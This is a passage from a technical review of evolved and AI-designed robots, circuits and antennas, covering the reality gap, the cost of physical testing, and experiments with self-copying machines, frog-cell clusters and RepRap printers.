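Their own method therefore returns to evolution for the body and keeps gradients for the controller. In each generation, 10,000 robots each produce one mutated or recombined offspring, every offspring gets 35 steps of training, and the best 10,000 of the 20,000 survive. Over 1,000 generations, the search tried 10 million designs, far more than any earlier search. The best robots' performance after training rose steadily across generations, while their performance before training hardly improved, so evolution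 was finding bodies that were easier to train. Some of this effect may come from the bias towards fast learners that Song and colleagues describe, since each robot got only 35 steps of training.

### Language models as designers

Like LASeR, RoboMorph uses a language model to propose new bodies. In Debate2Create, several models argue over designs that each pair a body with a reward, the running score the controller learns from.

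*When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Robotist, which also keeps written notes on what worked. Its loop has four steps.

- **Prompt.** GPT-5.5 receives the task, a parent body as a grid of digits, the parent's score, the results of earlier changes to it, and a design rule from the notes, such as supporting a central column of muscle with a rigid frame at the side.
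- **Propose.** The model returns altered grids. Each generation has 15 of these and 10 random mutations.
- **Score.** A program rejects bodies that are disconnected or have no muscles, then trains a controller for each of the others and records its score.
- **Revise.** The model updates its notes, including rules about what to avoid.

The baseline was a standard evolutionary search with the same number of tests. On the five-by-five grid, Auto-Robotist had a higher average score in all seven tasks, but some of the gains were tiny. It scored 9.55 against 9.54 in walking and 8.19 against 6.40 in carrying. The notes then helped on a ten-by-ten grid, where it won six tasks and tied the seventh. The largest gap was in carrying, where it scored 7.22 against 1.38. The baseline on this grid was weak, though. The evolutionary search's best small body, doubled in size, scored 3.41, more than the same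 search achieved on the large grid in 1,000 tests. Auto-Robotist also had what it had learned on the small grid to draw on, and its averages come from only three runs.

*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of improving a robot among four roles, all played by GPT-5.6. One role examines video frames and measurements of the current best robot and diagnoses its faults. Two others propose changes to the body and to the reward and review each other's drafts, and the fourth combines the proposals into six candidates. Each candidate starts with a copy of the current robot's controller and trains in the simulator. The current robot also gets more training, so new bodies don't win merely because they trained longer. The robot with the best score goes into the next round.

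The comparison covered five standard simulated robots. "Default" is the original body with a human-designed reward, and a higher score means the robot travelled further from its starting point during the trial.

| Robot | Default | Debate2Create | LACE-CRAFT without copied controllers | LACE-CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 27,363 | 33,045 | 54,806 | 63,397 |
| HalfCheetah | 18,344 | 20,072 | 25,147 | 27,456 |
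| Hopper | 4,378 | 6,195 | 6,600 | 7,126 |
| Swimmer | 898 | 6,637 | 4,279 | 9,733 |
| Walker2D | 10,114 | 17,362 | 10,919 | 18,467 |

LACE-CRAFT beat Debate2Create by 6.4% to 91.9%. Without copied controllers, it lost on Swimmer and Walker2D, so better bodies alone don't explain its advantage there. Each figure comes from three random seeds, but these repeated only the test of the finished robot, not the search, so they don't show how reliably a new search would beat Debate2Create.

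Other results also suggest that proposing bodies cleverly matters less than scoring them accurately. With AdaControl, plain random mutation found bodies that were about as good as LASeR's and more varied. *PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) used a grammar for assembling robots, which guaranteed that every body obeyed the structural rules. Its search method had the best average rank among 30 methods, but its lead over strong general-purpose methods was not statistically significant. Language models probably help most when there are few tests and many possible designs, as in the ten-by-ten carrying task.

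### A proof of optimality

Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, prove that their method, MISCO, eventually finds the best possible body. MISCO trains a neural network on good designs and uses it to generate new ones. The proof treats each update of the network as a weighted average,

new probabilities = (1 − w) × old probabilities + w × probabilities among the selected designs,

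and requires w to shrink as the generations pass. In generation t it may be no larger than 1 − log(t + 1)/log(t + 2), at least from some point onwards, but the sum of all the weights must still be infinite. The limit stops the network from abandoning any design too quickly. Every body it could generate at the start keeps enough probability that, over unlimited generations, the chance of never producing the best one falls to zero. After that, selection gradually moves all the probability onto the best designs.

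This guarantee is weaker than "provable optimality" suggests. A five-by-five grid with five kinds of block has about 3 × 10¹⁷ arrangements, and random sampling would also find the best one if it ran forever. The experiments tested 1,000 designs per task, or about one in every 300 trillion. With 25 designs per generation, they ran for 40 generations. By then the limit on w would be about 0.6%, which would mean very slow learning. The actual network learns by gradient steps, and the published algorithm has no step that enforces the limit.

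The proof also assumes that the best body, once found, always stays among the selected designs. A single unlucky training run could break that assumption by giving the best body a poor score. One of MISCO's two versions breaks it by design, because it picks its training examples at random, though higher-scoring ones are more likely to be picked.

A second theorem, about speed, assumes that any population short of the optimum has at least some fixed chance of closing a given share of the remaining gap within a set number of generations. For example, if each generation had at least a 10% chance of halving the gap, the expected gap would shrink by at least 5% per generation. The conclusion follows easily from the assumption, but Song and colleagues do not show that the assumption holds for any of their tasks. The experiments are better evidence of practical value. In a comparison with five other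 methods, averaged over three runs, the version of MISCO that concentrates on top designs found the best body in five of eight tasks.

### What simulation leaves untested

These experiments show that automated search can find good bodies in a design space that people defined. People also chose the tasks and the scores, and evolution exploits weaknesses in the scores. In the experiments by Strgar and colleagues, some populations evolved ever taller towers that tipped over in the right direction instead of walking. A simple friction model was adequate for flat ground but would have let robots climb vertical walls, so the researchers replaced it for rough terrain.

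Simulated parts also work without the hardware that real ones need. A muscle voxel expands on command, with no pump, battery or wiring. To find a design they could build, Strgar and colleagues ran a separate search that allowed at most two active springs, while their main experiments allowed up to 453 springs. The real springs worked by heating and cooling, much more slowly than the simulated ones. People switched them on and off in a fixed sequence because the built robot had no working version of the evolved controller.

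Checking a design before simulation does not solve this. Debnath and Roy Choudhury found that a body could satisfy every structural rule and still fail to walk, and that their geometric checks did not reliably predict which bodies would fail, even in the simulator. Wang and colleagues say the main practical risk of Auto-Robotist is that people will treat simulated results as hardware-ready designs. Measuring how much performance a design loses outside the simulator requires building the robot, as was done in the GOLEM project and, more recently, with legged metamachines.

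Manufacturing a robot raises problems that none of the scores measured. Wen and colleagues printed a four-legged robot to demonstrate their process, and it walked indoors. They had to simplify its torso for printing and design the screw holes by hand, and its thin connections tended to break because nobody had simulated the loads on them.

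## Experiments that evolved real circuits and robots

Engineers have evolved real hardware in two ways. Some run the whole search in simulation and build only the winner, so they discover the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real performance, after the search is over. Others build and test every candidate. This avoids the reality gap because real friction, heat and manufacturing errors affect every score, but each candidate takes time and material. In the talk that Robohub summarised, Winfield called the automated workshop needed for this second approach an "evofactory".

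Building every candidate is most practical when each new one costs almost nothing to make. This was true in electronics long before it was in robotics, because some chips can change their circuits on command.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported the first circuit evolved directly on a reprogrammable chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. A computer creates a new circuit by writing new bits, which takes almost no time.

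*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson didn't allow a clock or timing components, which would have made the task easy. The circuit had only 100 cells in one corner of the chip. A signal crosses each cell in less than five billionths of a second, so one cycle of even the 10 kHz tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long.

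Each description was a string of 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. The search started with 50 random strings and repeated four steps.

1. The computer loaded one string into the chip.
2. A tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while another circuit measured the average output voltage.
3. The program scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones.
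4. After testing all 50, the program kept the best string unchanged. It made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating strings from the whole population, including the best one, and higher-ranked strings were more likely to be parents. Mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

The scoring rule had to reward small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson recorded only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, and the search failed.

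None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations. At five seconds per test, the 250,000 tests took two to three weeks.

Thompson could hold the outputs of 68 of the 100 cells constant without changing the circuit's behaviour. A few of the other 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits normally exclude such effects, but nothing in the search ruled them out.

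These effects depend on the particular chip and its temperature. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. At 23.5 °C and at 43 °C, its output for one of the tones was unsteady. Thompson also suspected that it would fail on another chip of the same model, because every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances.

Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, but did not test a second chip in this study. In the new region, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Those generations took about seven hours of testing, which is acceptable for one chip but not for a million. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.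 The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

Thompson's experiment automated both design and selection, although he wrote the scoring rule. It involved no construction, because a conventional factory had already made every cell.

### NASA's evolved antenna

The best-known evolved device in practical use came from a search in simulation. NASA needed radio antennas for the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which launched on 22 March 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The designers ran two evolutionary searches, one that described each antenna as a branching set of construction instructions and one that described it as a list of numbers.

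The team built the best antenna from each search. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that both antennas outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues note that the contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, which is four wires wound into a spiral.

The requirements then changed because the satellites' orbit changed. The team mostly had to rewrite the fitness functions and run the searches again. Tech Briefs reports that the team designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes within a month. One of those designs became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The quick redesign is better evidence for the method than the win over the contractor, because that comparison involved only one human design.

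Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) found that laboratory measurements of their evolved antenna agreed well with the simulation. They expected similar success in other fields that have fast and accurate simulators. An antenna is easy to simulate accurately because it has no joints and doesn't touch the ground.

### GOLEM

Walking robots are harder to simulate. In the GOLEM project of 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simulated robots made of bars, free joints and motors that lengthen or shorten, all controlled by small neural networks. A 3D printer then made the parts for selected designs. The review *Toward Growing Robots* says that people had to assemble the parts and add the motors.

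The robots were simple even by the standards of the time. Hale, Angus and colleagues point out in *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution* that the robots had one type of motor, no sensors and an external power supply, and could only move from place to place.

The built robots did not move at the same speeds as their simulated versions. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project's researchers attributed the difference to an inaccurate friction model. Researchers on several later projects also blamed friction. Others found that motors were weaker than in simulation, that limbs hit each other in ways the simulator had not modelled, or that connections broke. GOLEM could not use such findings, because selection had ended before anyone built a robot.

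### A robot arm that built and tested every candidate

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, based every score on physical tests. Their "mother robot" was an industrial arm with a gripper and a supply of hot glue. It built small robots from wooden cubes and 6 cm cubic modules. Each module contained a motor, a battery and a microcontroller.

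The description was a list of building instructions made up of one to five genes. Each gene specified how the arm should turn the unfinished robot, which cube to pick up, how to turn that cube and where to glue it. The genes also set how the motors would move. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where an overhead camera measured how far it travelled in four or eight seconds. A program then chose the parents of the next generation.

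There were five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The speeds are averages for the best three robots in a generation.

| Experiment | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor, five tests per robot | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet, each robot built three times | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Carpet, fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam, starting from earlier successes | 5.0 | 7.2 |

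Speed rose in all five experiments, though not smoothly. Even designs that survived unchanged could score quite differently when the arm rebuilt and retested them. About 96% of the builds succeeded, and robots that failed during construction scored zero.

People still took every robot apart and cleaned off the glue so the modules could go into the next one. In the last experiment, a person also steadied half-built robots that would have fallen over and switched off motors that might have hit another part.

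The arm's abilities limited which robots could evolve. It could lift only 550 grams, so a robot could have no more than three motor modules. The robot also had to balance at every stage of construction. A checking program rejected 19% of mutated descriptions with one gene and 55% of those with three, so larger robots were harder to evolve. In the first four experiments, one type of body took over the population. In the fifth, where a person steadied the robots, new successful bodies were still appearing in the last generation.

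The fifth experiment also used more large mutations and started from better designs, so the extra variety can't all be due to the human help. Brodbeck and colleagues therefore examined the building limits separately, by generating 1.25 million random body descriptions on a computer. Under all the limits, the buildable bodies were as diverse as a set of 8.9 equally common types. That figure rose to 23.2 without the balance rule and to 35.6 without any of the limits. With a more capable builder, selection could therefore act on a much wider variety of bodies.

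### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration of British and Dutch universities, tried to let evolution vary the shapes of robots more freely. Hale and colleagues divided each robot into a skeleton, which a 3D printer makes new for each design, and "organs", which people make in advance and reuse. The organs provide the motors and electronics that the printers can't make. They include wheels, joints, sensors and a head that contains the battery and main computer.

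Small engineering choices also affected what evolved. The first wheel organ had its clip at a right angle to the wheel, which often made the wheel collide with the skeleton. The software discarded any wheel that collided, so the designs had fewer wheels than other organs. Moving the clip into line with the wheel made wheels more common, although nobody had intended to select for or against them.

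The project's robot fabricator has two printers, a store of organs and an arm that fits everything together. Buchanan and colleagues measured how long each stage took.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Printing the skeleton | 4 hours 3 minutes |
| Cooling and removing it from the printer | 25 minutes |
| Attaching the organs and cables | 3–6 minutes |

The arm works from fixed positions, with no camera to correct it. Only 11 of 20 assemblies succeeded. Four failed because the arm could not grip a part, usually because a person had put the part slightly out of place. Three failed because of cables, one because of the fixture that holds the robot, and one because of a communication fault. Brodbeck's arm succeeded much more often, but it handled only two kinds of cube and no cables. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a person must watch the process for now, since one mistake can ruin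 all the steps after it.

Their main experiment alternated between simulation and hardware. The robots' task was to explore a walled arena of 64 floor tiles, and the score was the share of tiles they visited. Ten separate searches each produced 50 simulated designs, and a program picked five of the 500 for their scores and novelty. Those five were built and tested, and the best four supplied the starting designs for the next round of simulated searches.

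The cycle ran four times and produced 20 physical robots. With controllers taken straight from simulation, performance rose from the first generation to the second and fell in the third. The simulated searches may have moved towards robots that did not transfer well. Buchanan and colleagues still see signs of overall improvement and call for longer experiments, but five robots per generation are too few to establish a trend.

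### A different reality gap for every robot

The project's clearest result concerns the reality gap. Buchanan and colleagues tested six evolved robots with nearly equal simulated scores, equivalent to 14 to 18 tiles. They ran each real robot ten times with the controller it had in simulation, then tried 100 slightly different controllers on it and retested the best one ten times.

The robots no longer performed equally well once they were built. Wheeled robots tended to get stuck on the small ridges between tiles. Legged robots did better on average, but their results varied more between runs. All six robots improved after trying new controllers, and the wheeled ones seemed to improve most.

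The loss depended on the body, so the simulator's ranking was unreliable. The timing of selection also mattered, because it would probably have favoured legs before the robots tried new controllers and wheels afterwards. Six robots are a small sample, but Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier project with a similar pattern, in which the gap between simulation and reality was larger for robots that dragged themselves along than for robots that stepped.

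### Legged metamachines

The most capable robots of this kind so far came from a search in simulation. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026), Yu, Matthews and colleagues built them from identical modules, each a complete robot. A module has two 24 cm rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. It weighs about 1.4 kg, has a single joint, and can roll, turn and jump by itself.

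Each module has 18 docking points, so two modules can fit together in 435 ways. Five modules can form roughly 100 billion different bodies.

The paper's procedure for searching this space involves no mutation or breeding, although news reports describe it as Darwinian. Tech Briefs says the algorithm bred new designs by combining or mutating old ones, and quotes Sam Kriegman, who led the study, on "mutation and selection". ScienceBlog's *AI-Evolved Robots Survive Amputation and Keep Running* repeats the quotation but also mentions Bayesian optimisation in eight dimensions.

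1. A program generated 500,000 random bodies and trained a neural network to summarise any body as eight numbers.
2. Bayesian optimisation chose which sets of eight numbers to try. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the points where it expects the greatest improvement.
3. For each chosen body, the program tried 4,096 random starting poses in simulation and kept the most promising one.
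4. It trained a controller for that body from scratch, and used the rewards from the end of training as the body's score.

The search therefore had no parents or offspring, so it was not evolutionary in the sense used here, although the paper calls the eight numbers a "genome" and the resulting robots "species". Bayesian optimisation was a sensible choice because each test required training a new controller, and the method works well with few tests.

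People also did some of the selecting. Yu and colleagues chose three of the discovered designs to build, with three, four and five modules. The three-module design came from runs that required symmetrical bodies. They added a four-legged robot of their own design. People assembled the robots by hand, with six screws and nuts at every joint between modules. The robots can't yet attach modules, rearrange themselves or make copies of themselves.

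The controllers had trained only on flat simulated ground, with random changes in friction, weight and other properties. Without further training, the robots walked outdoors over brick, grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots. The three-module robot sometimes flipped over on slippery leaves and righted itself. On a flat floor, the three discovered designs finished in the same order of speed as in simulation. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the simulation predicts which designs are faster, because three robots would finish in the right order by chance one time in six.

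Yu and colleagues tested whether the four-legged robot they had designed by hand could keep moving after losing limbs. For this test, they trained a controller on examples of successful walking with the whole body and with various limbs missing. The real robot kept moving after losing one hind leg, both hind legs, or everything except a single module. The training had included the loss of the same limbs, but with the cuts in different places. The team tested other combinations of missing limbs only in simulation.

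A detached module can also move by itself. Tech Briefs reports that a lost leg can roll back and rejoin the others, though a person would still have to bolt it on. A single module could roll over concrete and uneven bricks but not grass.

### The arithmetic of physical testing

These experiments built few robots because physical tests take so long. The time for a search is roughly

time = candidates × time per candidate / number of test stations.

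In a search over 10,000 candidates with stations running day and night, ten minutes per candidate might be enough for robots assembled from ready-made modules. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project needs about four hours to print one skeleton.

| Test stations | Ten minutes per candidate | Four hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 days | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 7 days | 167 days |
| 100 | 17 hours | 17 days |

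Adding stations stops helping once there is one for each candidate in a generation, because the next generation depends on the scores of the current one. A search with 100 generations of 100 candidates can therefore use at most 100 stations. A search with ten generations of 1,000 could use 1,000 stations and finish in 40 hours even if each test took four hours, but it would have only ten rounds in which to build on earlier improvements.

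Simulation already reaches that speed on ordinary computers. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) cites an earlier search that generated and tested 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors. Building and testing that many physical robots in the same time would take 42 stations if each candidate took ten minutes, or 1,000 stations if each took four hours.

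Real workshops are slower than the table suggests. Buchanan and colleagues expect one fabricator to produce about ten robots a week, because it would run only during working hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take 19 years. If only 11 of every 20 assemblies succeeded and each failure had to be rebuilt from scratch, the work would take 35 years.

The cheapest improvement is to add capacity at the slowest stage. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that 1,000 robots would take 23 months with one fabricator and one printer, 9 months with three printers, and 4 months with two fabricators that have three printers each. The arm needs only a few minutes per robot, so in principle it could serve dozens of printers.

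Another option is to avoid making a new body for each test. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible (2020)* describes a robot that changes its own shape, which allowed researchers to evolve its body entirely through physical tests. The robot is the mechanical equivalent of Thompson's reprogrammable chip. But as Hale and colleagues observe, evolution can change only the features of such robots that the designers made adjustable.

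When test results are noisy, each design needs more tests. The average of ten tests has about a third of the random error of a single test. Extra tests are easier to justify when a body takes a long time to build, because they add proportionally less time. For a robot that takes four hours to build and ten minutes to test, nine extra tests add an hour and a half, or 36%. Nine extra tests per circuit would have made Thompson's search ten times as long, because his circuits took almost no time to build.

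Simulators can save far more time by reducing the number of robots to build. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project built 1% of its simulated designs. At four hours per robot, a single station would need 17 days to build 1% of 10,000 candidates, instead of 4.6 years to build them all. This works only if the simulator's top 1% includes designs that are good in reality. The results from the six robots with nearly equal simulated scores suggest using simulation to eliminate poor designs and physical tests to rank the good ones.

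Physical results can also improve the simulator. Strgar and colleagues found that their built robots were weaker and slower than the simulated ones, and they recommend repeatedly measuring the hardware and revising the simulation to match. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier project in which people made one such revision by hand, and the second batch of robots behaved more like their simulations than the first batch did. But corrections are harder to reuse when the bodies keep changing, and a more detailed simulator takes longer to run each test.

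## Experiments with machines that copy, grow or repair themselves

In the experiments described so far, a separate arm, a printer or a team of people built each robot. Other researchers have tried to make one machine build the next. In *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), a stack of robotic cubes assembled a second stack. The modular robots in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow and replace their own parts. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with clusters of living frog cells. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) presents a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts.

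| Experiment | What the machine copied | What people supplied ready-made | Who controlled it | Could offspring inherit a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zykov and colleagues | A stack of four cubes | Complete cubes, already programmed, and power | A stored program | No, because new cubes came with their own program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robots of three and five modules | Complete modules | A human operator | Not shown |
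| Wyder and colleagues | No complete copy, but one robot helped another to form | Complete links with motors and batteries | A human operator | No |
| Kriegman and colleagues | A swimming cluster of cells | Living cells | Nobody steered the clusters, but people moved the offspring | No, because the offspring were round whatever the parent's shape |
| Jones and colleagues | The plastic parts of a printer | Motors, electronics, rods, belts and fasteners | People, who also assembled the copy | Yes, through design files that people edited |

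### Copying from finished modules

Each cube in the 2005 robot is about 10 cm wide and has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm. Electromagnets on the faces hold neighbouring cubes together or release them. Cornell University's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes builds another. The robot bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then fetch new ones from feeding stations and add them to the first. A robot can't reach over another of the same height, so the new robot helps by standing itself up. The process takes about two and a half minutes, and Zykov and colleagues report that people only had to restock the feeding stations.

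The robot copied itself without an operator, but from very complex parts. Every new cube already contained a motor, a processor and the complete program for replication, and the table supplied the electricity. The parent contributed only one cube and the arrangement of the others. If someone had improved the parent's program, the three cubes from the feeding stations would still have run the old one.

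A Lego robot from 2003 started with even larger pieces. According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, it followed lines on the ground to four pre-assembled subsystems and joined them into a working replica. The replica's controller already held the program. Both robots are much closer to the one that plugs a fuse into its neighbour than to NASA's lunar factory.

The 2026 robots need less from their surroundings. Their modules carry their own batteries, and the spare ones lie scattered on the floor. The parent walks to each spare and docks with it magnetically. The new modules then fold from a flat sheet into a three-dimensional body, and the two robots pull apart by moving in opposite directions. The parent keeps all its original modules. But a person steered the parent to every spare and judged by eye whether it had docked, so the process was less autonomous than in 2005.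 Zhang and colleagues report one success with each of two body shapes, which shows that the hardware can copy itself but doesn't establish how reliably.

### Robots that grow and replace parts

The robots in *Robot Metabolism* are made of bars called truss links. Each link is 28 cm long and can extend to 43 cm. It contains two motors, a small computer and batteries, and magnets at its ends can grip other links at a wide range of angles. The parts for each link cost more than $200. Wyder and colleagues required that a robot take in only energy and more robot parts, and that any help come from robots made of the same components.

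In the main demonstration, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into one flat shape, which crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then grew by adding a seventh link, which it used as a walking stick to move about two-thirds faster down a slope.

A person at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment, although some commands started pre-programmed movements. Even with this control, folding into a tetrahedron was hard. The team adjusted the obstacle course during 37 attempts, and the first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

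To find out how often such shapes would form by chance, the team simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands. The flat six-link shape formed in 44.3% of them, helped by starting positions that matched the physical experiment. The tetrahedron formed in none, so its true rate is probably below about 0.15% per run and could be zero. The simulations therefore don't support Wyder and colleagues' conclusion that the tetrahedron would have formed with more runs and that links could "grow" even if they acted randomly.

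The robots also recovered from two kinds of damage. Robots in three different shapes fell off a 30 cm ledge, broke apart and reconnected, though several other attempts failed. In another test, a seven-link robot replaced a "dead" link. Links are programmed to contract and let go when their batteries run low, and in this test the command to do so made the old link drop off and roll down the slope. The robot then toppled over twice to get into position and lifted a spare into place. It replaced the whole link and could not have repaired a worn motor inside it.

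The experiment closest to reproduction put a seven-link robot on a raised, slotted platform. The robot reached down through the slot and lifted the middle of a flat group of six links until they could close into a tetrahedron. The setup took 61 trials to develop, and after the last change, three of ten attempts succeeded. The new tetrahedron would still have needed a seventh link to match the robot that lifted it.

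### An evolved parent shape for frog-cell clusters

Living material can repair itself at a much finer scale. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment where clusters of frog cells were cut halfway through and closed the wound within 15 minutes. Such clusters can also produce new ones in a way that no other known animal or plant does.

Kriegman and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos. About 3,000 of these cells stick together in a sphere, which over five days grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that let it swim. The team put 12 of these spheres into a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming spheres. In dishes with loose cells but no swimming spheres, no offspring formed at any of the cell densities tested.

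The process soon died out. Each generation had fewer and smaller spheres than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. In four of five trials, the spheres produced only one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. One round takes a week in the laboratory, so the team used an evolutionary search in simulation to look for a parent shape that would keep replicating for more generations.

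1. The search started with 16 random shapes, each described by a small neural network.
2. The simulator put nine copies of a shape into a dish with 1,262 loose cells and ran it for three simulated seconds.
3. It removed the parents and every pile of 108 cells or fewer. Larger piles became the next generation, in a dish with fresh cells, and the process continued until no pile was large enough.
4. The program scored the shape by the number of generations it had reached.
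5. Each of the 16 shapes then produced one mutated copy, and the program added one new random shape. It compared shapes in pairs and deleted any that lost to a better shape from a younger line of descent, until 16 remained.

The score also gave partial credit:

score = generations reached + size of the last round's largest pile / 108.

A shape that reached two generations and then built a pile of 54 cells scored 2.5. Like Thompson's search, this one needed a graded score, because most random shapes produced no offspring. Favoring younger lines kept the population varied.

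The team ran 49 separate searches, each for 48 hours on eight graphics processors. The searches often produced a C shape with a narrow mouth, which collects loose cells and pushes them along. Of the shapes found, this was the best one that people could make by hand. The team flattened young spheres under a weight, cut them into Cs with a hot wire and forceps, and put 12 of them in a dish as before.

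| Parent shape | Trials | Rounds of replication in each trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| Evolved C shape | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |

The evolved shape raised the maximum from two rounds to four. The true difference may be larger, because a fungal infection ended the C-shape trial that reached only two. The difference is statistically significant, though there were only eight trials. A richer supply of cells doesn't explain it, because the spheres reached two rounds only at the highest density, 150 cells per square millimetre, whereas the C shapes reached three and four rounds at 61 and 91.

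However, the C shape was not inherited. C-shaped parents had round offspring, as spheres did, and their lines of descent still died out. These lines probably lasted more rounds because their first generation was larger, so later offspring took longer to shrink below the minimum size. Across all eight trials, the size of the first generation correlated strongly (0.93) with the number of rounds.

A mutation in a parent's DNA would also have been lost, because the offspring consisted entirely of loose cells from other embryos. In each round, people moved the 12 largest offspring to a fresh dish, but the clusters had no inherited differences for this selection to build on. Kriegman and colleagues note that nothing in the clusters clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description.

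They also suggest that such clusters could do useful work as they multiply. In a simulation, the clusters accidentally pushed wires together as they swam, which switched on lights. The number of lights grew with the square of time, so the clusters would eventually outperform any fixed number of robots that don't copy themselves. This growth depends on an ever-larger supply of cells and electronic components. Frogs can provide the cells, since one female can lay thousands of eggs a day, but the components would have to come from factories.

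### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer designed by the engineer Adrian Bowyer, starts from simpler materials. It melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. A commercial machine made the plastic parts for the first production model in 2007. In May 2008, that printer finished the plastic parts for a second one, and people assembled them. The second printer then printed a belt tensioner for itself in about 20 minutes.

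The share of its own parts that a RepRap makes depends on how the parts are counted. Jones and colleagues put it at 48%, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners are 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the figure to 13%. Some owners of a later model replaced its ball bearings with plain ones, which raised the share excluding fasteners to 57%. RepRap's *About* page gives a figure of 70% without showing how it was counted. None of these figures covers assembly, which Bowyer deliberately left to people because their hands are better at it.

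Builders have to buy the motors, electronics, steel rods, belts and fasteners, and they need callipers to calibrate the finished machine. These items are cheap, but they include the ones that limit closure in most other designs.

Jones and colleagues counted four RepRap machines at the start of 2008 and conservatively estimated 4,500 two and a half years later, including related designs, which is a doubling about every three months. They could not tell how many had come from other RepRaps, and companies were already selling similar printers with laser-cut frames. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of owners ever print another printer, because mass-produced ones cost much less. Most of the growth therefore probably came from ordinary manufacturing.

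### Copying from raw material

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no artificial machine had copied itself from raw materials without help, and none of the later experiments in this section did so. RepRap comes closest, but only for one material. It can print with a plastic made from plant starch, and the team thinks owners could make this plastic themselves from a small crop.

Motors have been harder to print, but researchers have recently made progress. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a rotating motor assembled by hand from printed parts. It worked poorly because the printed coils did not pack the wire tightly enough. In 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a motor that moves in a straight line. According to MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*, printing it took about three hours and used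 five materials costing about 50 cents in total, and the motor performed at least as well as similar ones made by more complex methods. People still had to magnetise part of it, and *Fully 3D-printed electric motor manufactured via multi-modal, multi-material extrusion* mentions some simple assembly. The group has yet to print a rotating motor, the kind a RepRap uses. RepRap's website still describes printing the chips that control such motors only as an ambition.

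### Improvement by inherited change

RepRap is the only one of these machines whose hardware improved through inherited changes. Users posted better designs online, and later machines inherited them. The second version, "Mendel", weighed 7 kg instead of the first version's 14 kg, cost €350 in materials instead of €500, and could print objects almost twice as large by volume. The share of parts it made for itself stayed at 48%.

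People proposed these changes and decided which to keep. Jones and colleagues compare the process to breeding Labradors from wolves. The printers pass on very little to their copies. If a child printer comes out slightly crooked, its owner corrects it with adjusting screws, so neither defects nor lucky improvements accumulate across generations.

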